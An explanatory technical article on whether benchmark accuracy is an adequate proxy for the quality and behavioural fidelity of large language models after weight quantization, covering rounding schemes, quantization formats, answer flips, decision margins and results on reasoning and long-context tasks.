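# Whether benchmark accuracy is an adequate proxy for model quality after weight quantization of large language models

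## What does weight quantization do, and how are quantized models usually judged?

A large language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Almost everything it learned in training is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Weight quantization rounds those numbers so that each takes 8 or 4 bits of storage instead of 16. The file shrinks to about half its size at 8 bits and to under a third at 4, so the model fits on cheaper hardware and often runs faster. Rounding also changes nearly every weight slightly, so the quantized model is not quite the same as the original. Developers usually judge whether it is good enough by running standard benchmarks and checking how much the average score has changed. It is harder to tell whether that average reflects the rest of the model's behaviour.

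A weight is a number by which a model multiplies an input. In the smallest example in *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026), an input of 2.0 is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 to give an output of 1.0. A layer of a real model does this for thousands of inputs at once and adds up the products, and the model stacks dozens of such layers. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training.

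At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, models take up a lot of storage. Rose cites a coding model with 80 billion parameters that takes 159.4 GB and does not count as big. Storing weights at 16 bits also slows the model down, because the processor has to read every weight from memory to produce one token for one user, and the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects the public measurements for models of 9 to 20 billion parameters. Quantizing a 14-billion-parameter model to 4 bits shrank it from about 28 GB to about 10 GB and made it 2.12 times as fast for a single user. The speed-up mostly disappears on a busy server, where one read of the weights serves many requests. Quantization made another model only 1.02 times as fast when it was handling 256 requests at once.

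### Rounding one group by hand

Quantization methods work on small groups of weights. In the simplest scheme, which Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, write out, each group gets a step size, its scale:

scale = (largest absolute weight in the group) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

Here N is the number of bits, so the divisor is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest integer and stores it. To use the weight, it multiplies the integer by the scale.

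In a group of four weights with values 0.12, −0.70, 0.33 and 0.04, the largest absolute value is 0.70, so the scale is 0.70/7 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.70/127 ≈ 0.0055 at 8 bits.

| Weight | 4-bit integer | Restored | Error | 8-bit integer | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 22 | 0.1213 | +0.0013 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.7 | 0 | −127 | −0.7000 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 60 | 0.3307 | +0.0007 |
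| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 | 7 | 0.0386 | −0.0014 |

The rounding error is at most half a step, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and less than 0.003 at 8 bits. At 4 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero. The largest weight is unchanged, but it sets the step for the other weights in its group. If it had been −7.0, the step would have been 1.0 and the other three weights would all have rounded to zero. Methods therefore keep groups small, often 128, 32 or 16 weights. Each group has to store its own scale, so a "4-bit" model usually averages somewhat more than 4 bits per weight.

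Some schemes also store an offset, which lets the 16 levels run from the group's minimum to its maximum. For this group, the levels would run from −0.70 to 0.33, with a finer step of about 0.07.

The error in the layer's output matters most. If all four inputs are 1, the output is −0.21 with the original weights, −0.209 with the 8-bit weights and −0.30 with the 4-bit weights. The three 4-bit errors have the same sign here, so they add up. In a real layer many would cancel, though not all.

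### Methods and formats

The procedure just described is called round-to-nearest, and it needs no data. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, report that it works well at 8 bits but fails to preserve accuracy at stronger compression. Their own method, GPTQ, is designed to preserve the layer's output instead of the individual weights. It runs some sample text through the model (called calibration data, though unrelated to whether a model's confidence is well calibrated), rounds the weights in turn, and after each rounding adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. Suppose the third and fourth inputs in the example always rise and fall together. Rounding the third weight from 0.33 to 0.3 leaves a shortfall of 0.03. GPTQ adds this to the fourth weight, 0.04, and the resulting 0.07 rounds up to 0.1. The fourth weight is now further from its true value than under plain rounding,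 but the sum is −0.20, much closer to the correct −0.21.

AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) also uses calibration data, but only to find which weights multiply large activations. Errors in those weights matter most because the activations magnify them. AWQ scales these weights up before rounding and scales the matching inputs down to compensate. Doubling the 0.04 weight gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1 and counts as 0.05 once the input is halved. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the group's step does not change. Lin and colleagues found that protecting about 1% of the weight channels undid most of the damage in a 3-bit model.

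llama.cpp, free software for running models on ordinary computers, uses the GGUF file format, which comes with a family of quantization recipes. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains that Q8_0 stores 8-bit integers in blocks of 32 with one scale each. Q4_K_M groups 256 weights into a super-block, divides that into smaller blocks with their own scales, and gives some parts of the model more bits than others. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open model from Meta, takes up 14.96 GiB in 16 bits, 7.95 GiB as Q8_0 and 4.58 GiB as Q4_K_M, which averages 4.89 bits per weight. These recipes grew out of community engineering, and according to *Llamas on the Web* (2026), their designers never explicitly stated the reasons for their choices.

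Two further formats replace integers with tiny floating-point numbers, whose steps are fine near zero and coarse further out. FP8 uses 8 bits and usually covers weights and activations alike. MXFP4 uses 4 bits. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization*, list everything an MXFP4 number can be: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Each block of 32 shares a scale that must be a power of two, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. With a scale of 1/8, the example group becomes 0.125, −0.75, 0.375 and 0.0625. The smallest weight survives this time, but the largest is off by 0.05. (OpenAI released its gpt-oss models directly in this format.)

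A model can therefore have many different 4-bit versions. Each combination of method, bit width and settings produces a different quantized copy, called a "build" from here on, with its own pattern of errors.

### Why activations are a separate matter

In the usual shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Rounding the activations as well as the weights lets the hardware multiply in low precision, which helps servers handling many requests. But rounding activations often harms the model more than rounding weights does.

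Weights are fixed, so a quantization method can choose their scales carefully in advance. Activations are harder to quantize because they depend on the prompt and a few of them are very large. Xiao and colleagues found outliers roughly 100 times larger than most other values. If one activation is 70 and the others are no bigger than 0.7, the 8-bit step is 70/127, or about 0.55, and every ordinary value rounds to −0.55, 0 or 0.55. In their tests of OPT-66B, an older Meta model, rounding activations to 8 bits cut average accuracy on four benchmarks from 69.5% to 32.9%, even with a separate scale for each token. Their method, SmoothQuant, divides the outlier channels by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which moves the difficulty from the activations to the weights, where rounding works better.

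With such remedies the damage can be small. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, tested the Llama 3.1 family and found that FP8 weights and activations were essentially lossless, while well-tuned 8-bit integers for both lowered accuracy by 1 to 3% per task. The damage is larger at 4 bits. Egiazarian and colleagues saw relative accuracy drops of about 10% after quantizing both weights and activations to MXFP4, although a purpose-built version of GPTQ recovered much of the loss. A bad result for a model with 4-bit activations is therefore weak evidence about a W4A16 build, which is what most people download.

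### The usual check

Fayyaz (2026) makes the standard promise in the subtitle of *Understanding W8A8 INT8 LLM quantization*, a tutorial from the software company Red Hat: "Half the size, better performance, same accuracy". The evidence for "same accuracy" normally comes from a handful of public benchmarks. MMLU, the most common, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Testers run the original model (at the precision in which it was evaluated, usually 16 bits) and the quantized model on the same questions, average each model's scores across benchmarks and compare the averages. If the averages differ by a point or two at most, testers tend to call the quantized model near-lossless.

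Kurt's study, a careful example of the practice, compares 13 GGUF builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common sense), IFEval (following instructions), MMLU and TruthfulQA (avoiding popular falsehoods). Four of the 14 rows show the pattern.

| Version | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Mean | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
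| 16-bit original | 77.63 | 72.51 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 54.79 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 77.48 | 72.52 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 54.81 | 69.41 | 7.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.41 | 72.35 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 54.49 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_S | 68.31 | 71.87 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 54.08 | 65.49 | 8.96 |

By the usual standard, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M pass and the 3-bit Q3_K_S fails. Q4_K_M's mean score across five benchmarks fell by only 0.32 points. It lost 1.07 points on MMLU, gained slightly on IFEval, and changed by 0.3 or less on the other three. Losses were similar in the published results that Kadvani and colleagues gathered, where 8-bit builds lost at most 0.77 points on the full MMLU and 4-bit integer builds lost 0.43 to 1.43.

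These figures are in percentage points, so a fall from 63.50% to 62.43% is a loss of 1.07 points, or 1.7% of the original score. Kurtić and colleagues instead report "recovery", the quantized model's score as a percentage of the original's. By this measure, the same loss in points looks larger when the original score is lower. Their 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost about one point on each of two benchmark suites, but recovery was 98.7% on the easier suite, where the original scored 74, and 96.1% on the harder one, where it scored under 28.

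Scores also have sampling error. A 95% interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples of questions. Under the formula that Kadvani and colleagues give, the interval extends about 0.8 points either side of an MMLU score like Kurt's. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems, it extends more than seven points either side.

The last column of the table, perplexity, is the common supplement to benchmark scores. It measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. Take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms, flip the sign and exponentiate:

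perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens) )

T is the number of tokens, and a lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7.32, about 14%, would have a perplexity of 7.32. The guide to llama.cpp's *Perplexity* tool describes perplexity as the project's main way of judging the loss from quantization, measured by convention on a set of Wikipedia articles. It warns that fine-tuned models typically have worse perplexity even when people rate their output higher. The project also supports KL divergence, which compares the quantized model's next-token probabilities with the original's.

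MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf speed contests, uses benchmark accuracy to check quantized models. It lets companies quantize the models they enter, so it needs a rule to stop them from sacrificing too much quality for speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons required entries in its main division to reach 99% of the 16-bit reference accuracy. For a newer contest built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, MLCommons (2026) set minimum scores on three hard tests of mathematics, science and coding. These rules are sensible for a speed contest, but they weren't designed to test whether a quantized model refuses the same requests as the original.

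### Capability and fidelity

"Quality" here can mean capability, which is how well the quantized model does tasks, or fidelity, which is how closely it behaves like the original model. A hobbyist who wants a coding assistant on a laptop may care only about capability. A company that tests a 16-bit model for dangerous answers, bias and overconfidence, and then serves a 4-bit version, depends on fidelity, because its test results apply to the 4-bit version only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

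A quantized model can score well on benchmarks without being faithful to the original. One of Kurt's 5-bit builds, Q5_0, averaged 69.92, slightly above the original. Kurt says the gain may be noise, but even a real improvement would be a departure from the original's behavior. Kurtić and colleagues measured fidelity separately from task scores by comparing the wording and meaning of quantized and original models' responses to the same prompts. Large quantized models stayed close to the original's phrasing, while small ones changed the sentence structure more but mostly kept the meaning.

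Benchmark accuracy measures capability fairly directly, at least on the tasks in the benchmark, but it measures fidelity to the original model only indirectly. A score counts how many answers are correct, not which ones, so a quantized model can lose some correct answers, gain others and still score the same as the original.

Accuracy is an adequate proxy only if a developer can infer, when a quantized model scores the same as the original, that the other behaviours that matter have changed little too. This inference has to hold across models and quantization methods. If it held for GPTQ builds of Llama but failed for GGUF builds of another model family, developers would still have to test the other behaviours to find out which case applied, so the proxy would save them no work.

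A correlation over the whole range of compression is not enough either, because heavy compression makes everything worse together, as Q3_K_S begins to show, and almost any measure will detect that. But all of Kurt's builds from 4 to 8 bits have means within 1.5 points of the original. These are the builds people actually approve, so the proxy has to work within that narrow range.

There is some reason to doubt that benchmark accuracy is an adequate proxy even for capability. Kurtić and colleagues made two W4A16 builds of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, one with GPTQ and one with AWQ. AWQ led by a negligible 0.23 points on academic benchmarks, but GPTQ led by 2.9 points on open-ended chat and coding tasks. The latter gap shrank to 0.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, and coding tests are small, so this is suggestive at best. How much change matters also depends on the behaviour.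 A one-point fall in MMLU is trivial for most uses, but a one-point rise in compliance with dangerous requests may matter for a service that receives millions of them.

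## How can accuracy stay level while many answers change?

To see how lost and gained answers can cancel out in a benchmark score, call a question a loss if the original gets it right and the build gets it wrong, and a gain if the reverse happens. As shares of all the questions on the test:

net shift in accuracy = gains − losses

flips = gains + losses

A flip is a test item that the original model gets right and the quantized model gets wrong, or the reverse. If equal numbers of items flip in each direction, accuracy stays the same, however many flips there are.

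In a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions, the original model gets 600 right and 400 wrong. After quantization, 5% of the right answers (30) become wrong. Of the wrong answers, 13% (52) change, and 40% of those (about 21) become right. Because these gains offset most of the losses, accuracy falls only from 60.0% to 59.1%, a drop most testers would accept, even though 5.1% of the answers flip between right and wrong. Another 31 answers change from one wrong option to another, which does not count as a flip.

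A pair of accuracy scores therefore puts only loose limits on the number of flips. The Q4_K_M build in Kurt's tests lost 1.07 points on MMLU, so at least 1.07% of the items must have flipped. The original model got 36.50% of the items wrong and the build got 37.57% wrong, so if they had missed entirely different items, 74.07% would have flipped. A figure near that maximum is very unlikely, but flip rates of 2% and 10% are both consistent with these scores.

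### Flip rates in real builds

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied this argument to quantized language models and coined the term "flips". They compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 family (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and the Yi family (6 and 34 billion) with up to six quantized builds of each: GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, SmoothQuant at W8A8, and the 8-bit and 4-bit schemes in the bitsandbytes library. In their main comparison, across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by 0 to 2% while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ (W8A16) produced almost no flips.

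Quantizing to 8 bits does not guarantee that few answers change. On MMLU, the SmoothQuant W8A8 build of Yi-34B changed 36.4% of the original model's right answers, compared with 3.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build. Damage that large would probably lower accuracy too. Dutta and colleagues ran SmoothQuant in different software from the other builds, which may account for part of the gap. But the bitsandbytes W8A8 builds, which ran in the same software as the rest, changed between 1.6% and 4.7% of right answers and over 7% of wrong ones.

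Flip rates also depended on the task and the model. The 4-bit bitsandbytes builds flipped 8 to 16% of MMLU items but only 3 to 6% of items on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. On GSM8K, where the model must write out a solution, they flipped 12 to 30%. Larger models flipped fewer items, though 4-bit builds of Llama-2-70B still flipped 3 to 8%.

These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the totals by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. Such changes hardly matter for a capability test, but a company that wants the quantized model to behave like the original would want to know about them.

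### Correct answers in common

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of items that both models get right. It converts easily into flips:

flips = original's accuracy + build's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

They applied it to llama.cpp builds of four models, from 8 bits down to 2. The highest agreement they found was 68.2%, for a 6-bit build of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. They mistakenly concluded that the remaining 31.8% of decisions had flipped, but that figure includes questions both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the build 71.0%, so the formula gives a flip rate of 15.4%.

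Rounding alone is unlikely to explain even the 15.4% figure. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 81.1% to 64.2% on ARC at 8 bits, then stayed within half a point of that score down to 4 bits. Vicuna-7B gained more than ten points at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits does not normally change accuracy this much. Kurt's Q8_0 build, for example, stayed within 0.15 points of its original on every test. More likely, Rababah and colleagues ran the original models with different software or prompts than the quantized versions. Their measure is sound, but their results cannot be used to estimate how many answers quantization changes.

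Correctness agreement also depends on both the original model's accuracy and how closely the quantized model matches it. A model that gets half the questions right would have an agreement of only 50% with a perfect copy of itself, even though no answers would flip.

### Why near-ties flip

On a multiple-choice test, a model gives each option a score and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the top two options, in probability or log-probability. Suppose option A scores 2.1 and option B scores 2.0. If rounding lowers A by 0.08 and raises B by 0.05, B now leads by 0.03 and the answer changes. If A had started at 4.0, the same shifts would have left the answer unchanged. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that the runner-up overtakes the leader if its score rises relative to the leader's by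 more than the margin, and that the leader stays ahead if every option's score moves by less than half the margin.

Any small disturbance can reverse a near-tie, so flips also occur without quantization. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports flips between two 16-bit formats. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) found that switching on a cache changed 36.2% of a 16-bit agent's runs. The figure was 75.0% with 4-bit weights.

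Margins also help explain why the number of gains is so close to the number of losses, which Dutta and colleagues found puzzling at first. One would expect far more losses than gains, because most models get more questions right than wrong and any change to a right answer makes it wrong. A wrong answer becomes right only if it changes to the one correct option.

But models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more easily. The table gives Dutta and colleagues' MMLU results, including the share of answers that changed in the 4-bit AWQ builds.

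| Original | Mean margin when right | Mean margin when wrong | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 8.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 6.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Yi-6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 6.8% | 17.6% |
| Yi-34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Wrong answers changed 1.8 to 3.7 times as often as right ones. When a wrong answer changed, it became correct more often than the one time in three expected by chance, because the remaining options are not equally likely. The correct option is presumably often a close second.

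Gains and losses need not balance exactly. In the invented test, they would have matched if 58% of the wrong answers that changed had become correct. How close a quantized model comes to that balance depends on the original model's accuracy, its margins and how often the correct option is the runner-up.

### Near-perfect cancellation, and how common it is

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, November 2026) provides some of the clearest examples. It tests reward models, which score answers numerically so that developers can train other models or pick the best of several drafts. It also tests ordinary language models acting as judges. In the main test, RewardBench, the model has to choose the better answer in each of 2,985 pairs, so every changed decision is a flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

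One judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed 6.37% of its decisions after 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization. Of these, 94 went from correct to wrong and 96 from wrong to correct, so its accuracy rose by 0.07 percentage points. A reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, quantized to NF4 (a 4-bit format from bitsandbytes), lost 60 correct decisions and gained 59, so its accuracy fell from 88.41% to 88.38%.

These are the extreme cases. The main results cover 24 builds of six reward models, and losses outnumber gains in every one. The imbalance was statistically significant at the 5% level in 19 of the 24, although four of those results did not survive a correction for the number of tests. The smallest model flipped 12.33% of its decisions under round-to-nearest and lost 4.96 points of accuracy, a drop any tester would notice. Accuracy can therefore reveal flips, but it becomes unreliable when the drop is small,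 which is when testers approve a build. The Llama-3.2-1B build just mentioned flipped 3.99% of its decisions and lost 0.03 points, while an NF4 build of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model flipped only 1.24% but lost 0.44. Accuracy alone would suggest that the Llama build is closer to its original, even though it changed about three times as many decisions.

Shewale and colleagues also confirmed that answers flip mostly where the original model's margin is small. They measured the disturbance from rounding as σ, the standard deviation of the changes in margin. Among the reward models, 88.9% to 100% of flips occurred where the original's margin was under 2σ. In the Qwen3 family under NF4, the share of decisions with margins under 2σ fell from 24.9% in the smallest model to 7.0% in the largest, which is consistent with the lower flip rates of larger models.

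### Noise, shrinkage or a constant shift?

The simplest model of these changes treats rounding as random noise added to the margin. If the noise follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An exact tie flips half the time, a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time and a margin of two σ about 2%. Fewer bits mean more noise: as *QuantiBias* (2026) points out, the rounding step in round-to-nearest doubles with every bit removed, so behaviours decided by a narrow margin change first and those decided by a wide margin hold out longer.

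This prediction works very well in some settings. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests it on two diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing left to right. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, 47% of the token choices with margins below 0.1 changed in one model and 51% in the other, close to the predicted 50%. Once σ was fitted to the data, the predicted rates differed from the observed ones by only 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points on average.

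The formula is less accurate in other cases. When Shewale and colleagues estimated σ from the change in margins instead of fitting it to the flips, the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, typically by 20 to 45%. For judges, it sometimes predicted far too few. One 3-billion-parameter judge flipped 37.6% of its decisions, compared with a predicted 23.6%, because judges also flipped at margins of three to five σ, where the formula gives almost no chance of a flip. For new data of the same kind, counting flips on 200 problems estimated the flip rate better than the formula did, with an average error of 0.99 percentage points compared with 2.35.

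Different quantization methods tend to damage the same examples. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on the same web texts and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors. The size of the activations inside the original model helps predict which examples will be damaged. Switching from GPTQ to AWQ may therefore help the worst-affected inputs less than one would hope.

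Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed a different account in August 2026, in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. As Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, describe it, quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size:

new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

with c usually below one. Wu and colleagues used this line to predict flip rates for 16 language models. Shrinkage cannot flip anything by itself: a margin of 1.0 multiplied by 0.8 is still positive, so the same option still leads. It brings decisions closer to a tie, where the constant b or some leftover noise can tip them over.

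Khan and Tiwari tested the proposal on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several named options, and found no real shrinkage. From 8 bits down to 3, c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while b fell from −0.02 to −1.23 and the scatter around the line grew. At 4 bits, with weights in groups of 32, the average margin dropped by a roughly constant 0.43 in log-probability, with a scatter of 1.30. The fitted line implied that 4.2% of decisions would change, and 5.4% did. Some of the downward shift may come from the measurement, because they compared the original's choice with the best of the other options after rounding, and noise tends to raise the best of several scores. The result shows that shrinkage is not universal, but it doesn't refute the proposal for large language models, because Laya is small and doesn't generate text.

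Other evidence of shrinking margins is mixed. Shewale and colleagues found that margins shrank in their round-to-nearest builds, but accounting for this improved the flip predictions in only 17 of 30 settings. *HiFA4* (2026) also reports narrower margins, even on questions that every version answered correctly, but that study applied 4-bit quantization to the attention calculation instead of the weights. Narrower margins on questions still answered correctly leave the score unchanged but make the next disturbance more likely to flip an answer.

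The accounts agree that the original model's margin is a good guide to which items will change. In Khan and Tiwari's 4-bit test, when an item that changed was paired with one that didn't, the changed item had the smaller original margin 91% of the time. The number of changes depends heavily on how many near-ties a test contains. Laya had a margin below 1 on only 4% of items in tasks like those it was trained for, but on 59% of public benchmark questions, where it was close to guessing. The same 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of its decisions on the familiar tasks and 21.4% on the benchmarks.

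The gap between the two models' probabilities also gives an estimate of how many answers change. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 altered copies of 19 models. The study divided the share of top next-token choices that changed by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The median ratio was 1.05. For weight rounding, Khan and Tiwari found a ratio of 0.92 on Laya's familiar tasks but 1.83 on the public questions, probably because so many of those were near-ties. A flip rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore be very inaccurate for another, even with the same build.

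### When a flip matters

Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make the output visibly worse. They checked using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 scoring the responses out of ten. The original Llama-2-70B scored 7.43, and its six builds scored between 6.80 and 7.23. The original Yi-34B scored 7.39, and the five builds tested scored between 7.05 and 7.34. Losses were larger on the second turn, up to 10% for Llama-2-70B. The researchers also read the responses and found that the 4-bit build of Llama-2-70B rambled more and often ignored instructions. When asked to convert numerical ratings to letter grades, for example, it gave 8.2 a B and 8.0 a B+.

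The MT-Bench scores are weaker evidence than they look. Dutta and colleagues attribute gains of about 0.3 points in two builds of Llama-2-13B to noise in GPT-4's marking, and noise of that size could also explain many of the losses. All six 70-billion-parameter builds are compared with the same baseline score, so if the original model scored high by chance, all six would look worse. The GPTQ W8A16 build lost 0.21 points despite that method's negligible flip rate. MMLU flips did correlate with MT-Bench losses among the larger models, but there were few such models. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the responses was subjective, and that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark.

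Many flips do the user no harm. If the original model was close to guessing, replacing its answer with another guess leaves the user no worse off on average. Sometimes the alternatives are equally good. Shewale and colleagues had the Llama-3.2-1B reward model and its NF4 build each choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, but the final answers differed for only 4.5%, and the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

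Flips matter more to someone who relies on particular answers. If a hospital has checked a model's responses to 1,000 standard questions, an equal number of gains and losses leaves it worse off, because the staff already knew about the errors that were fixed but had marked the newly wrong answers as safe.

Even when flips cancel out in the total score, they can also make one kind of failure more common. A near-tie usually flips to the runner-up, which is often a mistake the model already makes sometimes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in quantized agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The quantized agents mostly repeated the original's errors more often, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. Social bias can go undetected in the same way. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized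 Large Language Models* that up to 21% of responses flipped with no change in the overall bias score.

The risk is greater when someone is looking for the near-ties. Shewale and colleagues had another model write persuasive but wrong solutions to 1,260 mathematics problems, then asked reward models to pick the one correct solution out of four. In the four smaller models they tested from one family, round-to-nearest quantization caused 146 harmful flips and 54 helpful ones. The smallest chose a wrong solution 10.48% of the time, up from 5.87% before quantization. NF4 caused 73 harmful flips and 35 helpful ones in that family, but 13 harmful and 41 helpful in a second family. A flip count doesn't distinguish harmful flips from helpful ones, so a developer who expects hostile inputs has to test each build on them.

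## Do harder and longer tasks lose more than standard benchmarks?

At ordinary prompt lengths, a good 4-bit model usually does about as well as the original on both easy and hard tests. Larger losses occur on very long documents, in some small models, and with a few combinations of model and quantization method. Long tasks also give a quantized model more room to behave differently from the original while succeeding equally often. It may reach the answer by a different route, fail in different ways, or use more tokens, and the final score doesn't show these differences.

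### The case for trusting accuracy

The broadest evidence for relying on standard benchmarks comes from Kurtić and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They tuned their quantization settings on one suite of academic tests, then tested the quantized models on a harder suite, coding and open-ended chat. Models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W4A16) kept 99.4% of the original models' score on the first suite, at least 96% on the harder one and 98.9% on coding. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, their win rates fell by 0.7 to 1.8 points, within the margin of error.

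Some of the damage reported in other studies probably comes from poor quantization settings. Earlier researchers found that an 8-bit integer build of the 405-billion-parameter model scored 10 points below the FP8 build on the harder suite. Kurtić and colleagues cut the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the integer build properly.

They also tested six reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill versions of Llama and Qwen, and each answered every question 20 times to average out random variation. The table gives the original's score, then the W4A16 build's, on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition).

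| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 95.3 → 95.2 | 65.6 → 64.0 | 67.8 → 65.6 |
| Qwen-32B | 95.1 → 95.0 | 64.1 → 63.8 | 69.8 → 68.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 94.7 → 95.0 | 59.4 → 57.5 | 66.7 → 66.0 |
| Llama-8B | 90.2 → 89.9 | 49.3 → 47.1 | 49.3 → 46.3 |
| Qwen-7B | 93.7 → 93.3 | 50.5 → 49.8 | 53.2 → 50.9 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 84.7 → 82.5 | 35.4 → 33.2 | 30.1 → 24.6 |

Most of these losses are small, but they grow with difficulty. The average loss is 0.5 points on MATH-500, 1.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. AIME has only 30 questions and its scores vary by several points from run to run, so any single AIME result is weak evidence. Still, all six 4-bit builds lost points on it, while three of the six FP8 builds gained.

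The size of the margins may explain the pattern. A model that gets 95% of MATH-500 right probably has few near-ties there for rounding to flip. A test can also be too hard to reveal a loss. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama was already close to guessing on GPQA, so its score had little room to fall. Losses should be easiest to see on tasks that the original model often gets right, but not reliably.

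Results for newer models are similar. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, August 2026) tested GGUF builds of an open model from Alibaba. The 17 GB Q4_K_M build matched the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which a model works as an agent on 89 programming tasks, with up to three hours for each. It also matched the original on GPQA-Diamond, where the model wrote about 8,000 tokens of reasoning per question. *Qwen3.5 27B Latency and Throughput* (Marie, 2026) found that quantized versions of Qwen3.5, an earlier generation, were very close to the originals on most benchmarks.

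The Terminal-Bench result is good evidence against a large loss but only weak evidence against a small one, because with 89 tasks, a 70% pass rate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±9.5 points. Migdał did not run the Q8_0 build on that test. Unsloth, the company that publishes the builds, has since replaced most of the files.

Accuracy also works well for detecting the damage from extreme compression. Migdał's 1-bit builds scored near chance on GPQA-Diamond, and more reasoning made them worse because they more often ran out of tokens before answering. It is harder to tell how 4-bit builds perform on tasks that the usual benchmarks leave out.

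### Very long inputs

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. In the RULER test, the model must find facts hidden in long, irrelevant text. ONERULER does the same in 26 languages and includes cases where the correct answer is that nothing is hidden. In NoCHA, the model is given a whole book and must identify which of two similar claims about it is true.

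Across these tests and two writing tasks, the 8-bit models lost an average of 0.2 points with FP8 and 0.8 with GPTQ. The 4-bit models lost an average of 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with NF4. Losses in the retrieval tests grew with input length, and at 128,000 tokens the average loss across models reached 23 points with the worst 4-bit method.

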